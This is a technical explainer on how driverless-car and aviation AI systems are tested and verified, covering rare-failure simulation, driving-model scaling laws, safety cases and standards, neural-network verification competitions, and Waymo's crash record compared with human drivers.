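There is less public evidence about the companies' world models. Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how well simulated failures match real ones. Wayve says early studies found a close match between simulated and real driving results, and it says it now rejects only one-fifth as many synthetic tests as before. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety testing. Independent results from that project would be stronger evidence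 than the company's own statement.

### Estimating a one-in-a-million failure

Even a perfect simulator can be too slow if it imitates traffic faithfully. Suppose that the car fails in one simulated run out of a million. Engineers who want to observe 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%, need

100 × 1,000,000 = 100,000,000 runs

Importance sampling reduces the number of test runs needed by making dangerous situations more common in the tests than on the road. Suppose a car fails only when a child runs out from between parked cars. This happens in one run out of 100,000, and the car fails in a tenth of those cases. If engineers include this situation in one run out of 100, the car will fail in one run out of 1,000, and 100,000 runs will produce about 100 failures.

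The engineers then have to correct for the extra children. They give each failure a weight:

weight = how often the setting occurs in traffic / how often it occurs in the test

Here the weight is 1/100,000 divided by 1/100, or 1/1,000. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of runs:

(100 × 1/1,000) / 100,000 = 1/1,000,000

This is the true rate, and the engineers have found it with a thousandth of the runs.

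Liu and colleagues applied the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. They made the surrounding cars perform threatening manoeuvres more often than human drivers do, then weighted the results to correct for this. They estimated that Autoware would crash about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At that rate, plain simulation would also have produced many crashes, so the method will be more useful for cars that crash about as rarely as people.

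The tests also revealed faults nobody was looking for. Autoware stopped unexpectedly and could not get through certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the team reported it. In a separate test of 14 driving skills, Autoware passed six. It never hit a person at a crosswalk, but it had a collision 79% of the time when someone crossed elsewhere. Uber's software also had trouble handling people who crossed outside a crosswalk in 2018. On the real track, a Tesla passed both skills the team tested, but two skills are too few to compare the systems.

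Another way to reach rare failures is to approach them in stages. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) describes a method that starts with ordinary runs and keeps the ones that came closest to a failure. The program continues from those with new random events and repeats the selection. If a tenth of the runs get through each stage and the sixth stage is an actual crash, the crash probability is

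(1/10)⁶ = 1/1,000,000

### When the search misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can give a wrong answer that looks precise if engineers don't know all the ways a car can fail. Suppose another car merges in front of the tested car, and engineers measure the merge's timing in standard deviations from the average. The tested car crashes if the merge is more than 4.75 standard deviations late, which happens about once in a million encounters. It also crashes if the merge is more than 4 standard deviations early, which happens about 32 times in a million.

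Engineers who know only about late merges might centre their test on a value of 4.75. About half of the runs will end in a crash, and the weighted estimate will settle near one in a million, although the true rate is 33 in a million. An early merge of the dangerous size would appear about once in 10^18 test runs, so the engineers will never see one. Every new batch of runs will give nearly the same answer, which makes the estimate look reliable.

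*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen in a general version of the example. It proposes estimating an upper limit on the failure rate, using a network that learns a boundary around all the failures. The limit is guaranteed only if every case more extreme than a failure also fails. This isn't always true in traffic. A pedestrian who steps out slightly early may be hit, while one who steps out much earlier has crossed before the car arrives.

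A simpler precaution is to keep doing some ordinary runs. In the merging example, a million ordinary runs would include about 32 crashes from early merges, which would expose the mistake. This works because the missed failure is fairly common. If it happened once in a billion runs, engineers would need another way to find it, such as crash reports or a different search method.

The weights can also be wrong. If children run out from between parked cars ten times as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated failure rate will be ten times too low, however many runs the engineers do. A program that searches for crashes may also find absurd ones, since almost any car will crash if another driver is determined to hit it. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the self-driving company Waabi, notes that such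 searches often produce unrealistic behaviour. Its model learns to turn ordinary scenes into dangerous ones that resemble real and simulated examples. Liu's team left out cases in which the tested car would have to brake harder than any human driver in their data.

### Do more data and larger models reduce driving errors?

Finding a failure is only useful if developers can repair it, and their usual repair is more training. In language models, the average error falls predictably as developers add data, weights and computing power. It often follows a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the input cuts the error by the same percentage. Zheng and colleagues found such a law for driving:

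path error = constant × (amount of data)^−0.188

The path error is the average distance between the model's planned path and the one a person drove. Doubling the data cuts it by about 12%. Halving the error takes about 40 times as much data, and dividing it by ten would take more than 200,000 times as much, if the trend held that far.

Two other teams studied the question. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models with up to 118 million weights. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. All three teams then let their models drive in a simulator, where early mistakes affect what happens later.

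| Study | Largest training set | Path error | Driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Falls with more computing power | Failures fall in a similar way, towards a floor |
| Zheng and colleagues | About 30,000 hours | Falls with more data | Safety score improves quickly, then more slowly |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Falls with more data | No improvement beyond 256 hours |

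The path errors all fall predictably, but the driving results conflict. On two motorway scenes, the NVIDIA networks left the road about once a kilometre whether they had trained on 256 hours of data or far more. These networks worked from camera images, and the simulator's images may have differed too much from real ones. Waymo's models avoided this problem because they received a list of objects instead. Waymo's team also changed only the scale of one design.

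Waymo's result is the most encouraging, but its failures include both crashes and runs in which the car made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The team did not report crashes separately, so part of the improvement could come from cars that hesitate less. The fitted curve levels off above zero, so extra computing power might never remove some of the failures. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the causes of a similar floor in their models' training loss include limited data, missing details in the object lists and people's real unpredictability.

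Naumann and colleagues calculated how much driving data beyond 8,192 hours their smaller network would need to lower its path error further. A 1% reduction would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These figures may be too low, because a formula fitted to the smaller datasets had predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192. A larger network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours, so developers gain more by increasing data and network size together than by adding data alone.

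These averages don't show whether the gains extend to rare cases. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes* reports that leading end-to-end models crashed up to 26 times as often on a test with sudden lane changes and cut-ins as on a standard one. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked inside small research models for predictions of where other cars would go. With more training data, the models got better at ignoring irrelevant cars, but in near-collisions, information about the relevant car still appeared too late. Correcting the internal prediction usually made the planned path safer, which suggests that the late prediction contributed to the unsafe plans.

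Adding the right data seems to help more than adding a lot of it. Zheng and colleagues picked two manoeuvres that their model handled badly, including joining a main road from a side road. Doubling the examples of each, while keeping the whole dataset the same size, cut the path error for those manoeuvres by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling them cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. The extra examples numbered only hundreds or thousands, yet doubling a manoeuvre's examples reduced its error about as much as doubling the entire dataset would on average. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice by fitting a separate curve to each kind of driving data. Its method outperformed other ways of selecting data with up to 80% fewer examples.

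### Claims, arguments and evidence

No single test can show that a car is ready, so developers combine their test results in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

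A company might claim that one version of its software is acceptably safe for driverless taxis on city streets in Phoenix. It would break this into smaller claims and support each one separately:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car yields to people who cross the road | Simulated, track and road tests | The tests include only people at crosswalks |
| Simulated failures match real ones | Real events repeated in the simulator, simulated events staged on a track | A kind of weather for which there is no real data |
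| The car reaches a safe stop if a sensor fails | Tests with sensors switched off | A collision that the software misclassifies |
| The company will notice new faults quickly | Records from earlier releases | Events that the Critic doesn't flag |

The last column is important because a safety case can be detailed and well organised but still wrong. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre would have looked like good evidence for the third claim until one of its cars dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

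At Waymo, a steering committee and a safety board help decide whether to release a new version. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), they check that the remaining risk stays within targets set in advance, which makes it harder to relax the targets for a version the company is eager to release. Outsiders still have to trust Waymo's estimates, because its detailed testing methods are mostly secret. Liu and colleagues want independent testers to test every car as a black box and publish the results.

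Several documents now guide this work. ISO 26262 mainly covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error, and newer documents cover what it leaves out:

- ISO 21448, an international standard since 2022, covers hazards from a system that works as designed when the design isn't good enough. A camera blinded by low sun is an example.
- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which has not gone through the full process for an international standard.
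- UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover and how to assess it. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate.

Liu and colleagues object that these documents focus on the vehicle's own functions and don't measure how it behaves among other road users. This objection applies less to UL 4600, since a company could include Liu and colleagues' crash estimates as evidence in its safety case. American law doesn't require companies to follow any of the three documents.

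The United Nations went further on 24 June 2026, when its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that they must also keep monitoring their vehicles and report safety problems after release. UN News (2026) adds that auditors must check the company's safety management and that virtual tests must meet strict credibility criteria.

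The forum prepared two versions, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the technical regulation takes effect only through each country's rule-making, so its adoption in June did not by itself change what a carmaker may sell. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, both versions rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits systems whose failures nobody can list in advance, but two regulators could disagree about the same safety case.

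### What an update does to the evidence

A traditional safety case describes a fixed design, but a driverless car's software changes several times a year, so critics object that miles driven by the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculated that a company that is only 80% sure an update is harmless may need more test miles for it than it did for the original version.

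How long a fleet must drive to test a new software version depends on the kind of harm. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, it would have to go about three days without a reported crash, a week without an injury or 69 weeks without a death to show that the new version is probably no worse than human drivers on that measure. If the company updates its software every three months, no single version will drive far enough to provide the evidence about deaths.

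Developers can look for rare failures by comparing a new version of a system with the old one, which is usually very similar. For example, they can run both on the same 100,000 difficult scenes. If the versions behave differently in only 1,000, developers can study those and rely on much of the earlier evidence for the rest. This comparison covers only the scenes in the test set and assumes that the simulator reproduces them accurately. Waymo's August 2025 update passed the company's checks but still made cars drive past stopped school buses.

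Another reply is that the earlier miles are evidence about the company's methods. If the same process has produced many safe updates, the next one will probably be safe too. This is reasonable, but the record must be long to be strong evidence. After twenty updates in a row without a serious new fault, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of updates introduce such a fault. The calculation also assumes that all updates are equally risky, but a new prediction method may be far riskier than a corrected map.

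Companies can check larger changes more thoroughly. Waymo makes a formal decision on readiness "before any major advancement" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). It is difficult to recognise which changes are major, since a minor one can interact unexpectedly with an older feature.

Lee and colleagues suggest that developers of AI systems in general keep updating the safety case and link its claims to live measurements. For a driverless fleet, a rise in hard braking after an update could prompt developers to re-examine the claim that the cars yield to pedestrians. Together with a staged release, this limits how long a common fault can last. But a fault that causes one death per 100 million miles may not show up in the measurements until it kills someone.

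Software that is never updated keeps every fault that engineers already know about. Waymo needed new software to fix its failures around school buses, floodwater and closed motorway lanes, and each fix made the evidence from earlier versions slightly less relevant.

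## Can a network's behaviour be proved safe?

A test covers only the inputs that engineers ran. Formal verification tries to cover the rest with a mathematical proof. It takes a trained network *f*, a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and aims to show that

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) is in *Y*

For example, *X* might be every situation in which another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, and *Y* every advisory except "clear of conflict". Such a proof doesn't depend on how often each situation occurs or whether it appeared in training. However, it covers only the situations in *X*, and it is useful only if *Y* is well chosen.

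### A small proof

Many networks combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose that a tiny network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*)

Engineers want to prove that the output is never more than 1.5. The simplest method calculates a range of possible values at each step. The difference *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(*x* − *y*) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second term, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit, because the method doesn't account for *x* being unable to be both larger and smaller than *y* at the same time.

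Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x* ≥ *y*, the second term is zero and the output is *x* − *y*, which is at most 1. If *x* < *y*, the first term is zero and the output is *y* − *x*, again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. If the engineers had tried to prove a limit of 0.9, they would have found a counterexample, such as *x* = 1 and *y* = 0.

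Splitting can be expensive. With *n* units that each have two cases, there can be 2^*n* combinations, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90. A tighter bound can avoid some of the splitting. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2, so

output ≤ (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 + (*y* − *x* + 1)/2 = 1

Here *x* and *y* cancel, which proves the limit without splitting the problem into cases. Carrying ranges or lines like these through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation. The lines aren't exact (at *z* = 0, ReLU is 0 but the line gives 0.5), and the gaps add up over many layers. Modern programs therefore compute a bound for the whole set first, and split the problem only where the bound is too loose.

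### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Researchers developed many of these methods on ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table too large for aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory.

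In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that checked these networks against ten requirements. Reluplex treats a network as a set of linear equations plus ReLU conditions. It solves the equations first and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it can't satisfy the condition otherwise. Some of the original checks took seconds, some took days, and some never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest annual contest between such programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest included 186 ACAS Xu cases, each with a 116-second limit. Three programs solved them all, proving the requirement in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with splitting, solved most of the cases in less than three seconds each. The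 table shows its results on ACAS Xu and four groups of image networks.

| Network | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

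The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The winning program easily handled the largest network, VGG-16, but some of the VGG-16 cases let only a single pixel change. The transformers are tiny, but every pixel could change by one step of brightness, and the people who set the problems had removed the easy ones. Another program, ACT, proved all 200 transformer cases. No program proved any case for the networks that read traffic signs.

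Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this makes the network less accurate. One network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct under any such change. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Katz and colleagues also showed that this kind of checking is NP-complete. No known method for solving NP-complete problems is always fast, meaning that the method's running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them.

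Another member of the family is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". A ReLU network can represent such a puzzle. If 1 means true and 0 means false, then

ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

is 0 when the condition holds and 1 when it fails. The network also needs a way to reject values between 0 and 1. It can use A − ReLU(2A − 1), which is zero only if A is exactly 0 or 1. Finding an input that meets every condition then solves the puzzle. The competition included 100 random puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved them all. NP-completeness is a statement about the hardest cases, so it doesn't imply that a particular network is hard to check or that every method has to work through 2^*n* cases.

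The proof programs can have bugs too. The organisers penalised the winner for one wrong answer and the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, for 94. Some of those 94 may have been counterexamples that failed a check. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues want every program to eventually output its proof in a form that other software can check.

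### Safety nets for collision avoidance

If *X* is a finite list, engineers can check every item on it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) of the German Aerospace Center took this approach in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, published in August. They worked with two simplified public relatives of the ACAS X systems. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Each comes with a table of the correct advisory at every point on a grid of situations. The method has four steps:

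1. Train networks to reproduce the table.
2. Run the networks on every grid point.
3. Store the points they get wrong, with the correct advisories, in a second table, the safety net.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look it up in the safety net. If it isn't there, use the network's answer.

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, no matter how poor the networks are; better networks only make the safety net smaller.

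| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks and safety net | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

On a workstation, either system gives an answer in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and the aircraft needs only one a second.

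The guarantee assumes that the original table is right, and it applies only at the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Nobody has proved that the advisory for the nearest point is also right for an aircraft 4 degrees away from it. An earlier safety net, from 2021, covered the gaps between grid points. Its developers divided the situations into 304,000 boxes and used proof programs to check the network's advisories throughout each box, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. HCAS also fixes both aircraft's speeds, at 200 feet per second.

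Christensen and colleagues compare their memory figures with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X would need. This makes the savings look larger than they are, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems. A plain list with one byte per grid point would store all the HCAS advisories in about 2 MiB and the VCAS advisories in about 35 MiB. In both systems, that is less than the networks and safety net take up together. The team estimates that tighter storage could shrink the VCAS list to about 20 MiB. The method might save much more memory in a full-scale system, where a single part could have over a billion grid points, but the team hasn't built one and warns against using its sizes as a forecast.

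### Steering between the tested conditions

Nobody has a table of correct answers for every possible camera image. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, published in September, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) of Western Michigan University instead described a useful set of images with a single number. They trained four small end-to-end networks, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, to steer a car in the CARLA simulator. Two were for a highway and two for an urban main road with tighter bends. For each road, one network trained only in clear weather and the other also trained in fog, at night and in low sun. The car had one camera and drove at a constant 20 mph, and the network controlled only the steering.

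At many places along each route, the team rendered the same view in clear weather and in, for example, fog. They then blended the two:

image = clear image + *s* × (foggy image − clear image)

The number *s* runs from 0 for clear weather to 1 for full fog. Bound propagation gave a range guaranteed to contain the network's steering for every value of *s*. To keep the range tight, the team divided the values of *s* into 16 intervals and bounded the steering over each one separately.

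They also had to decide how much the steering could change. The lane left 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. A constant steering error moves the car sideways by

drift = *v*² × *T*² × error / (2 × *L*)

where *v* is the speed, *T* is how long the error lasts and *L* is the distance between the axles. At 8.94 metres a second, with *T* = 1.85 seconds and *L* = 3.005 metres, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. The team therefore tried to prove that fog could not change the average steering along the route by more than 0.84 degrees, even if its strength varied from place to place.

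Ten strengths at each of the urban road's 133 places would give 10^133 combinations, far too many to drive. The proof takes much less work because the worst possible average is the average of the worst values at each place. It needs 133 × 16 = 2,128 bounds, which a graphics processor can compute in a few minutes.

The team also drove each network through each full-strength condition for three laps.

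| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear weather only | Stayed in lane; proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved | Stayed in lane; proved |
| Urban, clear weather only | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved | Left lane; not proved |
| Urban, all conditions | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; not proved | Stayed in lane; proved |

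The proofs matched the driving in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, the method was right not to produce a proof, because the team found patterns of fog and darkness, varying from place to place, that changed the average steering by about 20% more than the limit. A test lap would not reveal this because it applies fog and darkness at the same strength everywhere.

The urban network trained only in clear weather had its largest steering changes at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. The change was 69% of the permitted limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun, but it reached 101% and 187% at intermediate strengths. The network would have passed a check of only the full-strength images in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues present this as a failure between the test cases. However, the car left its lane at full strength, where the calculated change was within the limit, so the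 intermediate images can't explain those failures. The calculation may have missed steering errors that cancel out in the average, or the new views the camera gets once the car drifts. The team has not yet driven the car in intermediate conditions.

The proofs also cover blended images, which may differ from real weather. An image halfway between day and night looks something like a double exposure rather than dusk. The team had earlier tried a standard formula for fog, and its images looked much like the simulator's fog, but the network reacted to them far more strongly. The blends could have a similar problem, because only their two endpoints come directly from the simulator.

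Finally, each proof limits only the change from clear-weather steering, so it doesn't cover errors that the network already makes in clear weather. The urban network trained in all conditions has a proof for low sun, but it still drifted up to 2.19 feet there, which was all the space available. It drifted up to 1.30 feet even in clear weather.

### Why "contains a pedestrian" is hard to prove things about

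Christensen and colleagues started from a table of right answers, and Ghalan and colleagues compared each network's steering with its own steering in clear weather, so neither group had to define what an image shows. To prove that a detector never misses a pedestrian, engineers would have to define *X* as the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. For the camera of the SMIRK braking system, that definition would be a condition on about 1.08 million numbers. Nobody knows how to write that condition, and anyone who did could use it as the detector.

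Researchers usually prove something narrower, which is that the network's answer for a photograph labelled by a person stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount. The competition included a simplified object detector for images of 52 by 52 pixels, and α,β-CROWN proved a property of this kind in 66 of 72 cases. Such proofs rule out some deliberately designed attacks, but they don't cover a pedestrian taking one step to the left, which changes many pixels by a lot. Allowing larger changes doesn't solve the problem because, as Ghalan and colleagues point out, a set large enough to include the same scene at night would also include images that no camera could produce. The proof can also hold for a wrong answer, since a detector that misses a pedestrian in one photograph may miss the same pedestrian in every similar one.

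One partial solution is to describe the scene with a few numbers and have another network generate the image. In one of the competition's problems, a generator takes the distance to a car ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a small camera image. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The programs had to prove that the estimate stayed close to the distance given to the generator. The correct answer is therefore known, and *X* has only five dimensions instead of thousands. α,β-CROWN proved eight cases, disproved 12 and left one unsolved. A similar problem joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and nine programs solved all 60 cases. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they don't cover a car with a broken tail light if the generator never produces one.

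Another competition problem uses a detailed 3D scan of a room, so the room's real geometry determines how the image changes when the camera moves. Programs solved 99 of 100 cases, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera changes that made robot arms fail in earlier tests were thousands of times larger.

Engineers can also leave perception out and prove something about the controller alone. They look for a set of states in which

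- every state is safe, and
- from every state, the controller's next action leads to another state in the set.

A machine that starts in the set then never leaves it. The competition had 12 control problems of this type, with two to six numbers describing the machine's state. Three programs solved them all, proving six and disproving six. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee than a runtime monitor without one, but it assumes that the controller receives the machine's true state and that the equations of motion are right. A related problem about a small drone used a trained network to approximate the equations of motion. If the controller gets the drone's position from a network that processes camera images, an error by that network can cause a crash even if the proof is valid.

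### Aviation guidance

Proofs would be especially valuable in aviation because no one can test for a billion flight hours before release. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, tried them on a modest example, a network that estimates how much longer a bearing will last. Its output is used for maintenance on the ground. Engineers can write useful requirements for such a network because its inputs are measurements with known meanings. For example, they can require the estimate to fall within a certain range whenever the measurements are within certain limits. Collins also contributed networks of this kind to the competition, where seven programs solved all 62 cases, proving 45 and disproving 17.

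EASA published draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, on 3 June 2026. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). The new draft adds Level 3, advanced automation, in which the person may be somewhere else or not involved during the operation (EASA, 2026). It also covers reinforcement learning and AI based on explicit symbols and rules. Comments closed on 12 August, and the guidance is not yet law.

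EASA (2026) wrote in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The agency expects evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating domain, including evidence about the training data, robustness tests and monitoring in service. The effort should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system.

The previous issue of the guidance, from 2024, also requires developers to put a numerical limit on how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. According to Christensen and colleagues, the guidance includes the caveat that theoretical limits of this kind are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Proposed Issue 03 splits the requirement into a part that developers address in advance and a part that they address by examining the finished network. The team argues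 that a safety net automatically meets the second part because it has no errors at any grid point. That argument works for a system whose inputs are rounded to a grid, but it would be much harder to make for camera images.

EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. It published a first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second was planned for 2026 and would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

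The aviation industry is writing its own standard to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary aircraft software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has worked on it since 2019 and will publish it as ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE once aimed to publish it by the end of 2025. After a draft went out for comment in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's current committee page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

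Until then, developers have to fit learned systems into processes designed for ordinary code. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that this is possible for some applications, such as reading runway signs, up to level C on a scale where A is the most critical. They conclude that the standard checking methods are not enough for levels A and B.

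## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Crash records can reflect hazards that a proof misses, because a proof covers only the inputs that engineers have defined. Waymo has the most useful record, because it publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

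| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 for its cars and about 58 for human drivers. Two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

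A count of 3 could be partly luck. If crashes happen independently and the true average for that distance is *λ*, the chance of seeing three or fewer is

e^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6)

This falls to 2.5% when *λ* is about 8.8, which is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Even then, Waymo's rate would be

1 − 8.8/58 ≈ 85%

below the benchmark. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, and the main question is whether the comparison is fair.

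### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. The results therefore don't cover the freeway driving that the company stopped in November 2026.

The researchers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as bad if compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles.

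Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

They also correct for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA puts at 32% of the total. If police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, then

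estimated true rate = recorded rate / 0.68

Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit every city. But the researchers don't apply the correction to airbag crashes or serious injuries, and Waymo's advantage in those categories is at least as large.

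### Hit from behind

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. In front-to-rear crashes they had 88, compared with a predicted 169, a reduction of only 48%. For front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, the reduction was 41%, the smallest statistically significant reduction for any crash type. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has much less control over being hit from behind.

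Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Fault was mixed or unclear in only four of the 78. Waymo wrote the crash reports, but police officers also found the Waymo not at fault in 87% of the 71 police reports that a local television station collected from the Phoenix area, according to Boing Boing (2025).

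A car that isn't legally at fault can still contribute to a crash, for example by braking when there is nothing ahead. The review found a couple of rear-end crashes that may have started this way. Most of Waymo's other likely mistakes also involved stopping. In Scottsdale, a Waymo car ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes. In 2023, a Cruise car had done harm by moving after a crash instead of staying still.

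In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

That crash falls outside Waymo's comparison because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Police records also omit untouched vehicles, so excluding them applies the same rule to human drivers and Waymo's cars. But a driverless car can stop in a freeway lane when it reaches the edge of its operating domain, and people seldom stop there. The rule may therefore leave out more of the harm caused by driverless cars than by people.

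### A separate count by an insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, filtered the companies' reports instead of estimating how many crashes people fail to report. They read accounts of 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%, and counted all of these as crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. The differences in the last column come from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

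| City | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
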